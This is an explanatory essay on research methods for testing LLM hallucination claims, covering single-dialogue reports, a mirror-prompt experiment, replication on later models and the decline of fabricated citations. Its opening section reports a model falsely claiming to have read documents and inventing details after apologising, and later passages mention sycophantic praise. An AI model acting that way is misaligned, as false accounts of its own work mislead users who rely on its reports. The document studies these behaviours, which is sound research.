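*Structural Inducements for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025), a preprint by an independent researcher, reports four "reproducible behaviours" from a single extended dialogue with an unnamed commercial model. This account is based on the preprint's first version, which has since been replaced. The model falsely claimed to have read documents, invented details such as page numbers, and treated unconventional research more sceptically than work from established institutions. In the fourth, the False-Correction Loop, it apologised for an error, claimed to have read the document this time, and immediately invented something else.

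The loop of apology followed by invention is specific enough for other people to look for, and a transcript could show that it happened. However, repetitions within one conversation are not independent, so ten loops in the same conversation count as one observation. A chat model receives the earlier turns as input, so after it has apologized and then invented something once, it may continue that pattern. Fan and colleagues saw a related effect in HalluHard, where models repeated some of their incorrect references in later turns.

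The preprint also attributes the behaviours to a "reward hierarchy" that favours coherence and engagement over accuracy. That explanation is plausible, and Kalai and colleagues also argue that incentives encourage models to guess. But a dialogue shows only the model's outputs, which other causes could also produce. For example, the model may have been unable to open the document while the user kept insisting that it read it.

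New dialogues could test some of these explanations. In one version, the user would correct the model and insist that it read the document again. In the other, the user would also tell the model that it may say it can't open the file. If the loop appeared in 60% of dialogues with the first version and 20% with the second, 20 to 30 dialogues of each would probably be enough to detect the difference. For the claim about institutional bias, the model could assess the same paper in two separate chats, once under a famous university's name and once under an unknown individual's.

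### The mirror experiment

In an Effective Altruism Forum post, IvY (2026) tested whether a model hallucinates less blindly when it has an accurate description of its own limits. One instance of the model received a "mirror" system prompt, which described "blind zones" (kinds of question that a model supposedly can't answer from real knowledge of itself) and gave it a way to flag them. A second instance received a generic system prompt. Both answered the same five questions, such as why they had chosen a particular word and whether they experienced anything.

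The mirror instance flagged four of the five questions. The difference from the baseline is not informative in itself, because only the mirror prompt explained how to flag an answer, which made a baseline rate of zero almost certain.

IvY recognises a version of this problem. A prompt full of language about uncertainty might make a model hedge on any question about itself, whether or not it had learned anything about its limits. Asked in the fifth question whether it was the same AI that had answered a question the day before, the mirror instance said no, without a flag. IvY argues that this counts against the hedging explanation, because a model that was simply hedging should have flagged that answer too.

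One unflagged answer is weak evidence. If hedging led a model to flag each question 80% of the time, it would flag exactly four out of five in 41% of experiments. The post also says that all five questions targeted blind zones, so a flag on the fifth could have counted as a success. IvY had already seen the answer when explaining why the question lay outside the blind zones. When either outcome would have supported the hypothesis, the observed pattern has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

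In the post, IvY identifies a more informative control, a system prompt with just as much language about uncertainty but no description of the blind zones, and says that nobody has run it. The experiment would also need more questions, half inside the blind zones and half outside, sorted by people who hadn't seen any answers. A model that merely hedges would flag both halves about equally often. Even a clear result would only concern how models talk about themselves, because none of the five questions tested whether the mirror prompt reduces invented facts about the world.

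### A layout that returned three times

Sato's study of designers included a small check on how much the design tool's outputs varied. After the main sessions, Sato ran three of one designer's prompts three times each. The layout was "generally consistent in 3 of 3 trials", while specific colours and typography differed in at least two of the three trials.

Sato explicitly declined to claim that this proved the outputs robust. That was right, because even three out of three is compatible with a true rate of 37%. It is also unclear what the layout depended on, because every prompt came from the same task, designing the top of a web page for a business software company, and such pages tend to look alike.

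The nine outputs could help show whether the recurring structure comes from the prompt. They form nine pairs from the same prompt and 27 pairs from different prompts. If the layouts match as often across prompts as within them, the similarity probably comes from the task or the tool. There are 280 ways to divide nine outputs into three groups of three, so a permutation test could give a p-value as low as 0.004.

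Tone needs the same comparison. Two evaluators rated trustworthiness, approachability and modernity as low, medium or high, and counted an output as similar to the original if at least two of the three ratings matched. Both judged the output similar in seven of nine cases. If the three ratings were equally common, unrelated pages would pass 26% of the time. But if 80% of business pages got the same rating on each quality, with the rest split evenly between the other two, unrelated pages would pass 73% of the time, and on average between six and seven of the nine would count as similar by chance.

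### What a single case can establish

A single verified case can show that a model behavior is possible. For example, one transcript with an invented page number refutes the claim that a model never invents page numbers. A single case can also document harm to a particular person or suggest a pattern precise enough to preregister.

A single dialogue gives very little information about how often the behaviour occurs. If the behaviour appears in one randomly chosen dialogue, the lower bound on its rate is 5%, with 95% confidence. Even that bound doesn't hold if someone published the dialogue because it was striking, since nobody knows how many unremarkable dialogues they left out.

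A single output can be strong evidence of a prompt effect if it would almost never occur under a neutral prompt. Suppose a researcher generates a random 12-digit reference number, places it in a prompt and finds it in the model's answer as the identifier of a paper that doesn't exist. The probability of the model producing that number by chance is about one in a trillion, so one generation is enough to show that the number came from the prompt. The researcher would still need neutral runs to find out whether the model would have invented a paper anyway, with a different number.

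## Repeating the measurement on later models

A controlled experiment shows how a particular model responded at a particular time. To check whether the result still holds, researchers can repeat the experiment on the same model, try new prompts that express the same idea, or test another model, but a failure to reproduce the result means something different in each case.

| Repeat | What it tests | What a failure suggests |
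|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompts | Whether the original result was reliable | Chance, a scoring error, an unrecorded setting or a silent update |
| Same model, new prompts for the same idea | Whether the idea matters, or only the original wording | The effect belongs to particular words or questions |
| Other or later models, same prompts | How widely the effect applies | The effect depends on the model, and the original result may still be correct |

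For Sato's tarot experiment, this would mean collecting fresh GPT-4o responses to the two tarot prompts, testing other pairs such as law and mythology on GPT-4o, and giving the original prompts to a current model.

A repeat measurement is hard to interpret if the prompts change along with the model. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found 195 fabricated references among 2,736 (7.1%) when testing ChatGPT-5 on orthopaedic guidelines. McCavitt and colleagues had earlier reported 7.9% for ChatGPT-4o mini. The newer model seems hardly better, but the two studies also differed in prompts, guidelines, accounts and browsing conditions, as the later paper points out. Harder questions in the later study could have hidden a real improvement.

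Reusing identical prompts can also mislead if a later model responds differently to the old wording. After the dispute over GPT-4 and prime numbers, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) noted that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the same capability. If an effect disappears on a later model, trying a few new prompts based on the same idea can show whether the idea no longer produces the effect or only the old wording fails to.

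Testing several models at once helps show whether a behaviour is general. Reiter (2026) argues in *comparing performance of llms is not very interesting* that readers have little use for a ranking of models that will probably be obsolete by the time they see it. A problem shared by every model tested is more interesting because it may not be a quirk of one of them.

### Fifty claims on twenty models

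Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated tests of 50 widely cited claims on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. The claims concern hallucination, reasoning, bias, sycophancy and other behaviours. For each claim, they ran the same set-up on all the models and expressed the result as a relative effect size, *e*, where 1 means the effect is as strong as in the original paper and 0 means it has disappeared.

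They then fitted a trend line through the results by release date and read off its value on 30 September 2026. They call a claim expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remains.

| Verdict | Claims | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 | 44% | Fabricating citations, miscounting letters, abandoning correct answers when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 | 34% | Inventing package names, hallucinating in niche subjects, judges preferring longer answers |
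| Persists | 8 | 16% | Mostly preferences and judgements |
| Strengthened | 3 | 6% | Judges preferring their own text, praise that follows the user's preference, uneven random numbers |

UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises coverage in *Nature*, reports that tendencies found in language models last about 16 months on average after the findings are published. Overcomplicating simple maths problems faded within about six weeks, while describing Black women as resilient disproportionately often lasted more than three years. The analysis has not been peer reviewed.

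The 44% applies only to these 50 claims, not to findings about language models in general. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% interval would run from 31% to 58%. The claims are also famous, and papers often become famous because they report large effects, some of which will be overestimates. If a paper overestimated an effect by a factor of two, a perfect repeat on the same model would give an e of about 0.5, and the claim would wrongly appear to have weakened.

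Reproduction checks can guard against this, and Queen and Zou report them along with their definitions of the measures. For an expired claim, the most useful check is whether the rebuilt test still finds the effect in the model that first showed it. If it doesn't, the prompts, settings or scorer may differ from the original in some way that matters, and a low e on newer models could come from the test rather than the models.

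The trend line also hides differences between models. Suppose five models released in the same month have relative effects of 0, 0, 0, 0.05 and 0.85. Their average is 0.18, which is low enough for the claim to expire, but the fifth model still shows most of the original effect. Queen and Zou state that this can happen. Someone choosing a model therefore needs the result for each model they are considering.

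A claim can be labeled "expired" when its effect has reversed. Earlier models preferred abstracts written by AI, but the fitted trend for this claim has since passed zero. If the reversal is real, a researcher who assumed that current models have no preference would be wrong.

### The case of fabricated citations

Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for short literature reviews on 42 topics. They searched databases and websites for each of the 636 works cited in the 84 reviews. GPT-3.5 had fabricated 55% of its citations, and GPT-4 18%.

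Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models and found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricate citations, though some models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on the study, Turner (2026) writes that the rate for the best current models is at or approaching zero.

The threshold for expiry is a fifth of 55%, or 11%, so a model that invented one citation in ten would meet it. GPT-4 already had an e of about 0.33 in the original study. If we ignore the different prompts, ChatGPT-5's 7.1% on the orthopaedic guidelines would correspond to an e of 0.13, but a reader checking 20 of its references would still expect one or two that don't exist.

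Showing that a rate is close to zero also takes a lot of data. The original reviews averaged between seven and eight citations each. If a new model wrote 42 reviews of that length, with about 320 citations in total, and invented none of them, the rule of three would put its rate of invented citations below 1%. If each review counts as one observation, though, up to 7% of reviews on similar topics could still contain at least one invented citation.

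Adding web search can change the measured hallucination rate as much as switching to a new model can. Web search cut Claude Opus 4.5's reference errors on HalluHard's research questions from 38.6% to 7%, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often*. Repeating an old test on a chatbot that now searches the web therefore measures the search tool as well as the model.

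Fabricated citations can become more common in published work even as the newest models produce fewer of them. UA.News quotes Maxim Topaz, a medical AI researcher at Columbia University, as cautioning that these citations have increased in scientific papers since 2023, probably because more people use language models, including older ones.

Invented package names have declined less in later models than invented citations. Queen and Zou class the package-name finding as weakened, meaning that more than a fifth of the original effect remains on the fitted trend. The security risk that Spracklen and colleagues described may remain too, since a lower overall rate doesn't show whether models repeat the remaining names less often.

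### An outdated result or a mistaken one

Developers have changed their models since 2023, so the near-zero rates in 2026 don't show that Walters and Wilder were wrong about GPT-3.5.

Running the original model again alongside a later one can help show whether a lower fabrication rate reflects a difference between the models or a problem with the original measurement. If GPT-3.5 still fabricates about half its citations and the later model almost none, the models differ and the original result has been reproduced. If neither fabricates many, the outcome is harder to interpret, because the original result may have come from chance or a scoring mistake, or GPT-3.5 may have been updated without notice.

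Sometimes the original study already compares an earlier model with a later one. Walters and Wilder checked citations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the same way, and classified 55% of GPT-3.5's and 18% of GPT-4's as fabricated. GPT-4's 18% would include any real works they failed to find. If they were equally likely to miss real works cited by either model, they wrongly classified at most about 18% of real works as fabricated, apart from sampling error, which is far too low to explain GPT-3.5's 55%.

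The scoring also has to suit the later model. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examine five popular tests of factual accuracy and warn that their answers can go out of date. For example, a newer model that names India as the most populous country would be scored wrong against an answer key written before India's population overtook China's. A researcher could mistake such scoring errors for hallucinations that had persisted in the newer model.

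### When the original model has gone

The original model is often no longer available. On 17 August 2026, Sarkar tried to query the 15 models named in his study of prompt structure, which came out the following month. Ten were unavailable, including four of the eight in his main comparison. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) tracks the same problem in medical research, partly by counting papers published after the model they used had been retired.

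Open-weight models are safer for repeat measurements because other copies remain when a provider stops hosting them. One of Sarkar's four models, Gemma 3 12B, disappeared from the service he used on 15 July, but researchers can still run the published weights on their own computers. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue that current closed models are generally ill-suited to scientific work, with some exceptions, and recommend that researchers justify their choice of model. For a study of how a popular closed chatbot affects people, that chatbot may be the only sensible choice, but a study of prompt wording in general could easily add an open-weight model.

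If a provider has announced a model's retirement date, it is worth running the old and new models side by side before then and saving every output. Once the old model is retired, other researchers can rescore the saved outputs to check whether the original labels were right, but they can't learn what the model would have written on another run.

Dates also matter when wording conclusions. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) describes a paper accepted three days before publication whose newest tested model was already about 287 days old. It recommends naming the tested system, dating the claim and adding later updates as new versions. For example, the statement "GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations in 2023" will stay true as new models appear. Applying that figure to language models in general was doubtful even in 2023, because GPT-4's rate was 18%.

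### Running the baseline again

To retest a claim about a prompt on a later model, researchers have to run the neutral prompt as well as the studied one. Otherwise, a general fall in hallucination can look like the loss of the prompt's effect.

In this invented example, an older model and a newer one each answer an angry prompt 200 times and a neutral prompt 200 times. The odds are the number of hallucinated answers divided by the number of other answers, and the odds ratio is the odds under the angry prompt divided by the odds under the neutral one.

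| Hallucinated answers | Neutral prompt | Angry prompt | Difference | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 (30%) | 90 (45%) | 15 points | 1.9 |
| Newer model | 8 (4%) | 16 (8%) | 4 points | 2.1 |

A new neutral baseline is needed to tell whether anger still affects the newer model's rate. A researcher who repeated only the angry prompt would see its rate fall from 45% to 8%, well below the older model's neutral rate, and might conclude that anger no longer matters. But the angry prompt would have given the same 8% if the newer model's neutral rate had also been 8% and anger had no effect.

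How much of the effect remains depends on the measure. The difference in points has shrunk to 4/15 (27%) of its original size, so it would count as weakened but not expired under Queen and Zou's threshold. The odds ratio has hardly changed. The difference in points is more useful for estimating how many extra false answers users will receive, while the odds ratio is often better for comparing models with very different baselines. The researcher should choose one measure before seeing the results.

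The lower rates also make the remaining effect harder to detect. A test that treats the answers as independent and unpaired gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the older model's difference, but about 0.09 for the newer model's. With 200 answers per prompt, an experiment would miss a true rise from 4% to 8% about 60% of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 550 answers per prompt. A repeat with the original sample size can therefore fail to detect a real effect simply because the newer model hallucinates less.

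Philippe Laban and colleagues repeated a test of long conversations on newer models. They compared how well models performed when a task arrived in pieces over several messages and when the same information came in one prompt. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that splitting the task led to a 33% loss on newer models, down from 39% on earlier ones. Because the researchers also reran the single-prompt baseline, the newer models' general improvement can't be mistaken for an ability to cope with split instructions.

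If the newer model's baseline is almost zero, harder questions may be the only way to see whether the prompt still has an effect. The researcher can run candidate questions under the neutral prompt and keep those on which the newer model sometimes hallucinates. Both models then need fresh runs of both prompts on the chosen questions. Some questions will have been chosen only because the model happened to hallucinate on them during selection, so reusing the selection runs as the baseline would inflate the neutral rate and could hide the prompt's effect.
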